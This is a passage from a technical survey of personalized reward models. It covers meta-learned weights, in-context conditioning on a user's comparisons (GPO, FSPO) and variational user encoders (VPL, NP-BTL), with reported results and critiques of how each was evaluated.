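Fitting each person's weights without meta-learning loses 1.8 points. Part of that loss may come from the base functions rather than the starting weights, because the full model's outer loop trains the base functions to work well after one inner step.

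The version without base functions uses a single network and adapts all of it in the inner loop. It adapts many more parameters but scores 1.1 points lower. This agrees with Raghu and colleagues' finding that, when data are scarce, changing a few weights on top of good features works better than changing the features.

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of base functions. Going from one to two improved results slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. A model with one base function can hardly personalize, because its only adaptable weight multiplies every score by the same number, which cannot change the order of two responses unless the weight turns negative. Adding a second function therefore lets the model rank responses differently for different users, but this helped only slightly.

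### What two weights can express

Even with two base functions, the model can represent only a narrow range of users. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so how the model ranks responses for a user depends on a single number, the angle of the point (wᵤ₁, wᵤ₂) around the origin.

Adapting only two weights protects strongly against overfitting. As the angle of the weight vector goes once around the circle, the predicted choice on each comparison flips exactly twice. Ten comparisons therefore divide the circle into at most 20 parts, so the model can reproduce at most 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten labels. With 32 adaptable coefficients, as in Barreto and colleagues' model, it could usually reproduce all of them. If two weights fit ten labels from a new user perfectly, the fit is evidence about the user's taste, because two weights could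 rarely fit ten random labels.

But the same restriction excludes many real differences between users. If one user cares about brevity, another about warmth, and a third about sources, and these qualities are unrelated, a single angle can't represent all three tastes accurately. The simulated users in PersonalLLM each combine ten reward models in different proportions, so they could differ in far more ways than two weights can capture.

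Using more than two base functions may have failed to improve results for at least two reasons. The differences between people in these datasets may be simple enough for two functions to describe, at least as Skywork-Reward represents them. Or a few noisy comparisons may be too little data to set more weights, even if more weights would describe people better. If so, the best number of weights depends on how much data each user provides. Cai and colleagues suggest meta-learning the full model to increase its capacity, provided that training remains stable and does not take too much compute.

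### The size of the step

The inner step size controls how far a new user's comparisons move the model from its starting point. In the worked example, any step size below about 0.11 leaves the held-out prediction wrong. A step size of 5 corrects it but gives the user's choice a probability of almost 99% after only three comparisons. If the user had chosen the other response, the log loss would be 4.3, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%.

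The right step size also depends on whether the system sums or averages the loss over comparisons. Ten comparisons that point the same way move the weights about ten times as far as one if the loss is summed, but only as far as one if it is averaged, even though ten consistent comparisons are much stronger evidence. Finn and colleagues noted that the outer loop can learn the step size so that the developer doesn't have to choose it, and Hejna and Sadigh learned it this way in their experiments.

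Meta Reward Modeling uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each gradient so that the first step moves every weight by approximately the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. For PRISM, that rate is 0.001. The paper describes one inner step per user, but the published example takes five, which would change each weight by about 0.005 in total. In the worked example, one such step would move the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.501, 0.499), and the held-out prediction would still be wrong.

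Such small changes can still matter if the base functions produce large scores that nearly cancel out, and the outer loop could train them to do this. Cai and colleagues' method becomes more accurate on new users as those users supply more comparisons, so the adaptation must change some rankings. But much of the method's accuracy could come from better shared functions and starting weights. Measuring accuracy on the same new users before and after the inner step would show how much the adaptation adds.

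Another option is to limit how far the parameters move in total. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that writes responses, not for a reward model. The method meta-learns a starting point for LoRA weights, small matrices added to a frozen model, and penalizes movement away from it. The penalty is proportional to 1/K for K examples, so it is five times stronger with two examples than with ten. It also increases when the model's predictions on those examples are uncertain. The same penalty could be added to a reward model's log loss, and would let the parameters move further as examples accumulate. The paper's headline gains don't show how much the penalty contributes, because the full system also uses a written summary of the user's preferences and learned inputs for each subject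 area.

### Computing cost

The compute and storage MAML needs depend mainly on how many parameters the inner step changes. Hejna and Sadigh could adapt whole networks because theirs had only three layers of 256 units. Doing the same with an eight-billion-parameter reward model would mean differentiating through an update to all eight billion parameters, then storing a changed copy of the model for every user.

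Wang and colleagues, who developed the forward-pass method, object that adapting parameters by backpropagation takes a lot of computation, particularly when users' preferences change and the system has to adapt repeatedly. The objection applies strongly to methods that change weights deep inside a language model, but much less to Meta Reward Modeling. Its inner step differentiates with respect to two weights, so even the full second-order calculation takes little computation, and the large model processes each response only once. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that two nested loops require more computation than ordinary training, but most of the extra computation happens before any new user arrives.

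### One starting point for everyone

A single starting point has to be within a few gradient steps of every user. If users differ widely, their query gradients pull it in conflicting directions, and it may end up too far from all of them. Larger steps would let it adapt to more distant users but increase the risk of overfitting.

Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, train several starting points instead. Each is for an aligner, a small model that adjusts a language model's responses, and is adapted to a user with 20 examples. The method first groups users by the criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty, on which the initial aligner serves them worst given their priorities. It then divides these groups by the corrections that users need, and meta-learns one starting point per group.

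On UltraFeedback, the average score for matching users' priorities with eight groups was 0.79 for one base model and 0.67 for another. With a single shared starting point, the scores were 0.74 and 0.61. However, the single starting point also lacked the final stage of meta-learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping. When Yang and colleagues changed only how they formed the groups, the average rose from 0.70 to 0.72.

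The method also relies on information that a new user may not supply. Each user in these experiments has a numerical weight for every criterion, and the system uses those weights to choose a group. A reward model that receives only comparisons would have to infer the group from the same few labels used for the inner step, and a wrong choice would begin the adaptation from the wrong starting point.

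## In-context conditioning on the user's comparisons

A reward model can adapt to a user without any change to its weights if its input includes the user's comparisons. This doesn't require setting a step size or first choosing a group of users, because the model adapts in the same calculation that produces the score. The hard part is getting the model to use the comparisons well.

### Adaptation without a fixed rule

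MAML fixes the adaptation rule in advance as a few steps of gradient descent, whereas black-box meta-learning learns the rule during training. A general-purpose network, usually a transformer, takes the support set and a query as one sequence and outputs a prediction for the query. The rule h is whatever calculation the network performs on the examples, and the shared parameters ω are the network's weights. Without a separate inner loop, the outer loop is ordinary training on many such sequences, each built from one user's comparisons.

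A transformer combines information from different parts of its input using attention, which can produce much the same result as a gradient step. The user in the MAML example made three comparisons, with feature differences of (1, −1), (0.5, −1) and (1, 0). To predict the held-out comparison, whose difference is (0.3, −0.5), an attention layer could take the dot product of the new difference with each of the earlier ones, which gives similarities of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.3. Their sum is positive, so the layer would predict that the user prefers the first response. A gradient step from weights of zero leads to the same prediction, since it adds up the three differences before taking the dot product of the total with the new one. If the user had made the opposite choices, every similarity would change sign, and so would the prediction.

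Gradient descent responds to the labels in this way by design, but a black-box network does so only if it learns to during training. It could instead learn to rely on the topics of the earlier prompts or to ignore the examples altogether. But it can also learn rules that a gradient step on a few weights cannot express. For example, it could infer from a user's choice between two weekend plans that they have young children, and apply that to a question about holidays.

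### Prompting an untrained judge

The simplest way to condition on comparisons requires no training across users. A developer prompts an existing language model to act as a judge and includes the user's past comparisons in the prompt. In a template from *EpiPersona* (2026), each past comparison consists of a conversation, two responses and a line stating whether the user chose "First" or "Second". The current conversation and its two candidate responses follow, and the model predicts which one the user is more likely to choose.

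*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) tested such judges on 32 trained annotators. Each annotator made 100 judgments on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing one of two responses or "neutral". The judges were four language models from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best, and received one to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments.

| Examples in the input | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
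|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Examples improved accuracy only slightly, and it leveled off after four of them. Explanations helped more than labels alone but took much longer to collect. When He and colleagues replaced an annotator's examples with other people's, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness, so the judges were using some information about the individual.

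That information was limited. The judges did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts an annotator's most frequent label. This comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because He and colleagues balanced the examples between neutral and other judgments, which hid how often each annotator chose neutral. On the roughly one in five judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges matched the annotator about 36% of the time. Following the majority would score zero on these, but picking one of the three labels at random would score 33%.

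Larger models make better use of examples. Ryan and colleagues gave language-model judges a selection of each user's past comparisons, with model-written reasoning about the choices. This raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 56.7% to 62.0% on their filtered Chatbot Arena data and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell by a point on Arena and did not change on PRISM. For each user, the system tried ten sets of examples and kept the one with which the judge best predicted some of that user's other choices, so a judge given a random selection might gain less.

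Longer histories can also make predictions worse. *LUCid* (2026) tests whether language models can use information about a person that is scattered through past conversations. Accuracy was 74.4% with only the relevant history, 60.3% with a few irrelevant conversations added, and 47.5% with a larger history, barely above the 46.1% with no history. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) also found that adding raw records sometimes lowered performance at predicting what a particular person will find persuasive. Neither task uses comparisons, but the same problem arises when a judge is given 30 of a user's comparisons and only two bear on the current question.

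### Group Preference Optimization

Training across users can teach a network how to use the examples. In Group Preference Optimization (GPO), Zhao and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a separate, much smaller transformer. The language model turns each prompt-response pair into one vector, or embedding, by averaging its vectors for all the tokens (words and word fragments). The system then attaches the group's score for that response, so each labeled example becomes a single token for the small transformer. For responses whose scores the transformer must predict, the token has a zero in place of the score.

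With m context examples drawn at random from a training group's data and the rest as targets, training minimizes

−Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, context )

where xᵢ is the embedding of target i and yᵢ is the group's score for it. In the experiments, m varied at random between 10 and 100, so that a single network could work with different numbers of examples.

The order of the examples carries no information about a group's preferences, but an ordinary transformer could give a different prediction for each order. GPO therefore leaves out the positional encodings that normally mark each token's position. Without them, the network could not match scores to responses if the two were separate tokens, so each token contains both.

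A mask also controls which tokens can exchange information. Context examples can attend to one another. Each target can attend to the context but not to other targets, so a response's predicted score does not depend on which other responses the system scores at the same time. Zhao and colleagues compared this design with a standard transformer that had positional encodings and predicted the targets one after another. On survey data, GPO scored 0.80 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to a group's answers, and the standard transformer scored 0.77 to 0.78.

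The main tests used multiple-choice surveys and scored each answer by the share of a group that chose it. Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with 15 or 20 context examples depending on the language model. GPO beat the next-best method by 7.1% on average for US demographic groups and by 8.4% for countries. The method closest to it overall was the language model itself, fine-tuned across groups to use examples in its prompt. This took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. Without that fine-tuning, the same language models did worse with examples than with none, perhaps because the prompt format was unlike anything in their training data.

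These groups were not entirely new to GPO, because the US groups overlap (the same respondent can be male, Protestant and Republican) and all groups answered the same questions. GPO could learn how people generally answered a question and then adjust for the new group. Another test used 100 individuals from each of 15 surveys. GPO trained on 40% of them and predicted 18 answers from each of the others, given 12 of that person's answers as context. It again did best across the 15 topics, but these people were also answering a fixed questionnaire.

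Zhao and colleagues describe a version for comparisons but did not test it. Each context example would contain two responses, and the network would predict which one wins. To choose among several responses, the system would compare every pair and pick the response that wins most often. This would take 120 predictions for 16 responses.

Ryan and colleagues later tested GPO on real users' comparisons. It reached 54% to 58% on Chatbot Arena and 55% to 56% on PRISM, depending on the language model that supplied the embeddings. A shared reward model reached 68% to 71% on Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM, but it had the advantage of training on the unfiltered data, about 23,000 entries from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. GPO trained on the filtered benchmark, which has only 23 training users from Arena and 280 from PRISM, very few for a method that has to learn from differences between users. GPO's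 transformer also starts from random weights, so it has to learn how to judge responses in general from the same small dataset.

### FSPO's prompt and objective

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduced few-shot preference optimization, which trains the language model itself to use a user's comparisons. The input contains N earlier prompts, each with the response the user preferred and the one they rejected, followed by a new prompt. For instance, a user may have preferred taking the kids to a museum over a bar crawl. If the new prompt is a request to plan a five-day trip to Mexico, training makes a family-friendly itinerary more likely and one built around nightlife less likely.

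Each training step draws a user, a random subset S of that user's comparisons, and a held-out comparison on prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. Let π(y | x, S) be the probability that the model writes response y given the prompt and the examples, and let π_ref be a frozen reference copy of the model from before preference training. Define

h = log [ π(y⁺ | x, S) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, S) ] − log [ π(y⁻ | x, S) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, S) ]

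The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², averaged over users, subsets and held-out comparisons, where β is a positive constant. The quantity h measures how much training has favored the preferred response over the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference model, should be e⁵ or about 148 times the rejected one's. Spread over a 300-token response, this is a change of less than 2% per token.

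This loss is called IPO. Training has two stages, each a single pass through the data. The first makes the preferred responses more likely given the examples, and the second applies IPO. Each time a user recurs in training, the examples are a newly drawn subset of that user's comparisons.

### One network as reward model and policy

FSPO has no final layer that outputs a score. Its reward is implicit in the probabilities:

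r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x, S) / π_ref(y | x, S) ]

The formula comes from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the two models' output distributions differ. The policy (the model that writes responses) that best achieves this goal is

π(y | x, S) = π_ref(y | x, S) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

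where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives the implicit reward plus β log Z. Since Z is the same for every response to a given prompt and support set, it cancels when the system compares two responses. If β is 0.1 and the trained model is twice as likely as the reference to write response A but half as likely to write response B, A's reward is higher by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

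One network can therefore score and write responses for a user, with no separate reinforcement learning for each person. The IPO loss pulls the gap in implicit reward toward 1/2 for any value of β, whereas the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model would keep widening the gap as long as the labels were consistent. The choice of loss made little difference in practice. On the largest test, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons with IPO and 81.3% with DPO, which applies the log loss to the same implicit reward.

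### Describing the user first

In an extended version of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then answers the prompt given both the comparisons and the description. Singh and colleagues call this user description rationalization (RAT). To train the model to write these descriptions, they sample several from it and treat those closer in meaning to the user's true description as preferred. This training requires a true description of each user, so in practice it uses simulated users.

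In one example, the true user is a 53-year-old woman in North America who writes a travel blog, loves spontaneous adventures and values mental well-being. The generated description is of someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth. It matches her general outlook fairly well, but leaves out her love of travel and adds a concern for environmental sustainability that is not in the true description.

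The model infers the written description from the comparisons, so the description adds no new information about the user. It can still help because writing it gives the model more computation for the inference, and because language models have had much more training in following written descriptions than in inferring tastes from pairs of responses. The description raised FSPO's win rate on the largest test from 82.6% to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% that an untrained model reached when given the true description.

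### A million synthetic preferences

A model trained across users can still learn shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained two small language models on UF-P-2. Including examples in the input raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to 97% for one model and nearly 100% for the other, but accuracy on test comparisons was only 53% and 52%. The models had memorized answers to the training cases, perhaps by recognizing particular questions in the history, and their predictions barely changed when the researchers reversed the labels in the input.

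Singh and colleagues designed their training data to prevent such shortcuts. They borrowed the idea of domain randomization from robotics, where a robot trained in many varied simulations can cope with a real environment as one more variation. Here each simulated user plays the part of one environment. The data comprise 1.378 million examples, including the test sets, in three domains:

- Reviews asks for reviews of films, books and shows, and users differ in whether they want positive or negative reviews and short or long ones.
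- ELIX asks for explanations suited to the user's education. The easy version has five levels, from elementary school to expert, and the hard version has 550 users who know more about some subjects than others.
- Roleplay asks general questions, such as what to do at the weekend, on behalf of 1,500 simulated people who differ in age, gender, location and many personal details.

The responses had to be varied enough to reveal different tastes. When a single model generated ten answers to each question, their average similarity was 0.94, even with high randomness. For Roleplay, Singh and colleagues first had a model list different viewpoints, such as learning to cook from videos, from a recipe book or in a class, and then generated an answer for each one. Using several language models as well lowered the similarity to 0.71.

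The labels also had to be consistent. A short description of a user leaves most preferences open, so a model labeling comparisons for that user might favor vegan recipes in one and a steakhouse in another. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description to justify it. The system then relabeled the user's comparisons with the fuller description. This reduced the average entropy of the labels, a measure of their randomness, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and 0.13 corresponds to making the same choice about 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues also dropped comparisons whose labels changed when the responses were swapped, and regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much.

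Filling in details at random makes the simulated users less stereotyped, but it also breaks connections between preferences. Among real people, a taste for camping may predict a taste for simple food. If a simulated user's food preference is random, the user's other comparisons cannot predict it, so a model trained on such data will learn to make fewer inferences of this kind.

### Results with simulated users

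Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. GPT-4o received each simulated user's full description and judged whether that user would prefer the method's response or the original model's. The table gives the share of these comparisons that each method won, so 50% means no improvement. All questions were new to the models. The new users in Reviews wanted combinations, such as short and negative, that were absent from the training data.

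| Method | Reviews, training users | Reviews, new users | ELIX-easy | ELIX-hard | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no training | 69.1% | 59.1% | 92.4% | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Examples, trained to imitate preferred responses | 65.6% | 70.7% | 91.2% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| FSPO with description | 92.3% | 84.6% | – | – | 90.3% |

Singh and colleagues report an overall win rate of 87%. The plain average of the FSPO row is 85%, or 91% if the scores with a description are used where they exist. Singh and colleagues label the second method in the table GPO on Roleplay, but it fine-tunes the whole language model instead of training a small transformer on embeddings, so its 62.8% is not a result for Zhao and colleagues' design.

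Prompting without training came close to FSPO on ELIX-easy, where a single example can show whether someone wants an explanation for a child or an expert. It did much worse on Roleplay, where the preferences are subtler. Training across users therefore seems to matter most when the examples do not make the preference obvious.

Much of FSPO's win rate on Roleplay does not come from personalization. A model trained with IPO on everyone's comparisons together, with no information about the user, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. Conditioning on the user's comparisons added another 10 points. The number of examples made a large difference:

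| Examples from the user | FSPO's win rate on Roleplay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

FSPO only matched the shared model with four examples, and did worse than it with one or two. Training on more of each user's preferences also helped overall. With 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of them, the win rates were 70.1%, 69.5%, 78.3% and 82.6%. The paper calls this increase monotonic, although the win rate dipped slightly at 25%.

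The evaluation may also be biased toward FSPO. GPT-4o scored the responses with a prompt much like the one used to label the training data, so a model trained on those labels has learned which responses this kind of judge scores highly. A test with people avoids this problem.

### Tests with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, split evenly by gender and continent. Each person first labeled nine comparisons, then chose between two responses to each of 11 new questions. FSPO generated one response with the person's nine comparisons in its input, and a baseline model generated the other. The researchers matched the responses for length (about 250 words), formatting and number of viewpoints, and randomized their order.

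Participants preferred FSPO's response to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on the dataset's responses 72.3% of the time. The result rules out chance and shows that training entirely on simulated users can produce responses that real people like better. It does not show that the nine comparisons caused the improvement. On Roleplay, the shared IPO model received no information about the user and still beat the same original model 72.4% of the time, but the human study did not include this model. The percentages are not directly comparable because the judges were different, but a general improvement in responses, rather than adaptation to each user, could explain much of the result with real people.

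Giving FSPO a different participant's nine comparisons would have settled this. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for predicting online purchases, includes a similar control that replaces each user's shopping history with another user's history of the same length. Accuracy with the replacement stays close to the level with no history, whereas the user's own history improves it substantially. The swap of annotators' examples by He and colleagues served the same purpose.

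Singh and colleagues also used FSPO as a reward model on PRISM, a test that involves real people's choices and no generated answers. It predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, against 61.7% for a shared IPO model. Other results on PRISM are far lower: Cai and colleagues' best accuracy for new users was 64.9%, and Ryan and colleagues' GPO reached 56%. Singh and colleagues do not report the number of test users, the number of examples from each, or how they divided the users' conversations, so overlapping comparisons may have leaked some of the answers. Until someone repeats the test with whole conversations held out, the result is weak evidence for a 21-point gain over the shared model.

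Simulated and real users also differ in what they ask. Singh and colleagues chose everyday recommendation questions and avoided politics and values, partly out of concern about reinforcing people's biases. PRISM's volunteers mostly discussed politics and values. A model that has learned to infer what kind of holiday someone likes may be much worse at inferring how they want a chatbot to discuss religion.

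### Cost, context length and updates

Conditioning on examples requires no training for each user, but it adds computation to every response. If responses average 250 words, eight comparisons contain more than 4,000 words, or about 5,300 tokens. A model that doesn't reuse earlier computation must process all of them to score a single response of about 330 tokens. Scoring with FSPO's implicit reward also requires a second pass, through the reference model, although generating a response does not.

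If the comparisons come first in the input, the system can process them once and cache the results for later prompts, which removes much of the repeated work. For Llama 3.2 3B, the cache for 5,300 tokens takes up about 600 megabytes per user, while the text takes up a few tens of kilobytes. A service with millions of users would keep the text and rebuild the cache when someone returned. Even with a cache, new tokens still have to attend to the stored ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, scoring a batch of responses with the comparisons in the input took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as scoring it with their method, which stores the comparisons in a few of the model's weights.

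Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *POPI* that methods such as GPO and FSPO need long inputs and are sensitive to noise in them. *POPI* replaces the examples with a short written summary, which can make the input up to ten times shorter. The objection about length applies mainly to FSPO. GPO compresses each example into one token, so its transformer can process a hundred examples with little compute, but it loses any detail that the embedding leaves out.

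Singh and colleagues' model can take about 128,000 tokens of input, enough for roughly 190 comparisons of this size. Few new users will reach that limit, but long-standing users might. The system would then have to choose which comparisons to include, as the retrieval step in *EpiPersona*'s template does.

Updates are simple because the system only has to store the text of the comparisons. A new comparison takes effect on the next response, and deleting one removes its influence completely. The stored comparisons remain usable when the developer switches to a better language model, whereas weights fitted to the old model would not.

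## Encoders that turn a preference history into a user vector

An amortized encoder processes a user's comparisons once and compresses them into a user vector, z, which takes up a few kilobytes. Keeping the comparisons in the input instead means processing thousands of tokens for every score or storing a cache of several hundred megabytes. The reward model scores response y to prompt x as r(x, y, z), so the same response can score differently for different users. Training happens once, across many users, and computing z for a new user then takes only one forward pass through the encoder.

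The reward model gets all its information about the user from z, but training can produce an encoder whose z contains nothing useful. Much of the work since 2024 has tried to explain and prevent this.

### Order and number of comparisons

Like GPO's transformer, an encoder should ignore the order of a user's comparisons, which says little about their tastes. It should also accept any number of them, since some users will label three and others thirty. It can do both if it processes each comparison separately and then combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on order. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a standard design of this kind called a Deep Set:

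z = h₂( (1/N) Σⱼ h₁(preferredⱼ, rejectedⱼ) )

The network h₁ turns each of the N comparisons into a vector. Its input always lists the preferred response first, so the order encodes the label. A second network, h₂, turns the average of these vectors into z.

Averaging produces the same z from ten identical comparisons as from one, so z can't reflect the amount of evidence. Adding the vectors preserves that information. In their language experiments, Kobalczyk and colleagues pass the comparisons through an attention layer, so that the encoding of each one can depend on the others, and then sum the results.

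In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) object that Variational Preference Learning (VPL; Poddar et al., 2024) accepts only a fixed number of comparisons, so they had to train a new VPL model for every number they tested. This limit applies to the robot-control version, whose first layer has a fixed input size. The language version accepts a varying number because it uses attention over the set of comparisons, and Poddar and colleagues trained it on UF-P-4 with two to eight comparisons per user.

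### The objective of Variational Preference Learning

VPL treats z as an unobserved cause of a user's choices. Before the user has labeled anything, z follows a prior distribution p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Given z, the Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability of each label:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Since nobody observes z, the probability of a user's labels is an average over all its possible values:

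p(labels) = ∫ p(labels | z) p(z) dz

With hundreds of dimensions, this integral is impractical to compute. The encoder makes the problem manageable by proposing which values of z are plausible for this user. From the support set S it computes a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each dimension, which define a Gaussian q(z | S). Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over q:

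log p(labels) = log E_q[ p(labels | z) p(z) / q(z | S) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(labels) ≥ E_q[ log p(labels | z) ] − KL( q(z | S) ‖ p(z) )

VPL maximizes the right-hand side, with a weight β on the second term.

The first term is the expected log-likelihood. To estimate it, the system draws z = μ + s × ε, where ε is random noise, and checks how well the reward model uses that z to predict the user's labels. In the language experiments, these labels come from held-out comparisons, as in the general meta-learning objective.

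The second term is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. In one dimension it equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, where the encoder's output gives no information about the user, and 2.3 when μ = 2 and s = 0.5. The penalty discourages the encoder from overfitting to a few labels. It also keeps user vectors in the region that the prior covers, so developers can draw random vectors from the prior when they train a language model or robot to serve many kinds of user.

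The penalty also discourages the encoder from putting information about the user in z, and at β = 1 it can be too strong. Averaged over users, the divergence is at least as large as the amount of information z contains about the support set. Knowing z can't improve the expected log-likelihood of a single held-out comparison by more than that amount. So if training pairs each support set with one held-out comparison, as VPL's language version does, the expected improvement never exceeds the penalty, and ignoring the user is an optimal solution. With 20 held-out comparisons per support set, the objective would add up the improvements on all 20 and subtract the penalty only once.

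In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on Pets and to zero on the UltraFeedback data. With β at zero, the loss has no term that keeps the encoder's distribution wide, and random variation in z mostly makes predictions worse, so training tends to shrink s. The best-known language results for VPL come from an encoder trained this way, without the term that makes the method variational, so the width of its distributions is a poor measure of uncertainty about the user. In the robot tasks, where β rose as high as 1 during training, Poddar and colleagues also used the width to choose which questions to ask.

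### What VPL achieved in 2024

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with GPT-2, an old and very small language model, on simulated users.

| Data | Shared model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2, contested comparisons only | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL reached 76.4% accuracy on UF-P-2. The encoder received eight comparisons per user, and one is enough to tell the two types apart, so most of the remaining errors probably came from misjudging responses rather than misidentifying users. A shared model trained and tested only on users who prefer honesty reached 77.0%, which also suggests that even perfect knowledge of the user would not have raised accuracy much further. VPL scored 77.2% on the same data, so adding an encoder did not reduce accuracy when all users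 had the same preference.

VPL still beat the shared model when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in the support sets at test time. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information, and VPL's accuracy fell to the shared model's level.

To train on the larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues repeated each labeled comparison four or eight times, each time with a different support set from the same user. They call this repetition essential. With only one support set per comparison, the network could memorize which answer went with which set.

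The robot tasks included moving to the user's preferred location in a maze and putting a bowl in the user's preferred place. Robots trained on a shared reward model tended to settle on one goal for everyone. Those trained with VPL usually reached each user's goal, including in a version with 100 simulated users who ranked five places differently.

### Rewards on different scales

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales. This mismatch doesn't show up in accuracy, but it became a problem when the rewards were used to train a robot or language model. Comparisons constrain only the difference between two scores, and if a user's labels are perfectly consistent, multiplying all the scores by ten lowers the log loss further. The scale of each user's rewards then depends on arbitrary details of training. If one user's rewards range from 0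 to 2 and another's from 0 to 20, a policy trained on both will mostly learn to please the second. The scores also can't show where users disagree most, because a one-point gap means something different for each user.

Their remedy replaces the raw reward of an option with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other options in the data:

scaled reward of A = average over B of σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

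This is the Borda count again, computed for one user instead of the whole population. Suppose three options have raw rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the first user and 0, 10 and 20 for the second. Comparing each option with the other two gives scaled rewards of 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81 for the first user and almost exactly 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. Scaling reduces the difference in range between the two users from tenfold to less than twofold.

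In the maze, this scaling worked better than dividing all rewards by the largest one. Dividing each user's rewards by their average failed badly. In a box-placing task, the scaling did about as well as dividing by the largest reward. Like any Borda count, the scaled reward reflects how often the user would prefer an option, not how much the choice matters to them. Poddar and colleagues tested it only on robot control. For a chatbot, the alternatives would presumably have to be other responses to the same prompt, which the system would need to generate and score.

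### Neural processes

Kobalczyk and colleagues' reward model, NP-BTL, is a neural process, a kind of network that researchers had already used for new users in recommender systems. Its encoder outputs a single vector z rather than a distribution, and training uses no prior or divergence term. The training loss is the log loss on 20 comparisons from the user, given a support set whose size varies at random from zero to ten. The support comparisons are among those 20, so the model can lower its loss partly by repeating labels it has already received, but the researchers exclude them when they measure accuracy.

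In practice, NP-BTL is close to VPL with β set to zero. The clearest differences are that NP-BTL adds no noise to z and that its training includes empty support sets, so the model also works for users who haven't labeled anything yet.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first simulated two equally common types of user who disagree on half of all comparisons. The encoder's accuracy was 75% before it saw any of a user's comparisons, the same as a shared model's, and rose to 80% after one, 88% after three and 97% after ten. Any comparison on which the two types disagree reveals the user's type, so perfect inference would have reached 87.5% after one comparison and 97% after three, which means the encoder needed about three times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

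On UltraFeedback comparisons where helpfulness and honesty conflict, a shared model scored 50%. Given ten comparisons, NP-BTL nearly matched separate models trained on each type of user. It also improved with more comparisons when each simulated user had their own weighting of the criteria, so it did more than sort users into two groups.

These tests used only contested comparisons. To study the effect of uncontested ones, Kobalczyk and colleagues first calculated the lowest possible error in identifying which of two types a user belongs to from one comparison. If the types agree on a share a of comparisons, this error is a/2, because an uncontested comparison gives no information about the type and a guess is wrong half the time. They then trained NP-BTL on UltraFeedback data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the comparisons were contested. As expected, uncontested comparisons in the support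 set lowered accuracy for all three models. The model trained on 50% contested comparisons was also much worse than the other two at predicting contested choices. When many support sets contain little information about the user, training does less to teach the encoder to use them.

### Posterior collapse

In the worst case, the encoder outputs the same distribution for every input, a well-known failure of variational models called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim were the first to report it in preference learning. When they trained VPL on their larger versions of UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, μ often drifted to 0 and s to 1 for every user. Replacing z with random noise from the prior then made almost no difference to the predictions, so VPL was effectively a shared reward model with an unused input.

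Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, varied, ambiguous text comparisons are hard to compress into a vector, so z is unstable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model also receives the full prompt and response, from which it can already predict many labels. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder gets no useful gradient from the predictions, and only the divergence penalty still acts on it, pushing it toward the prior.

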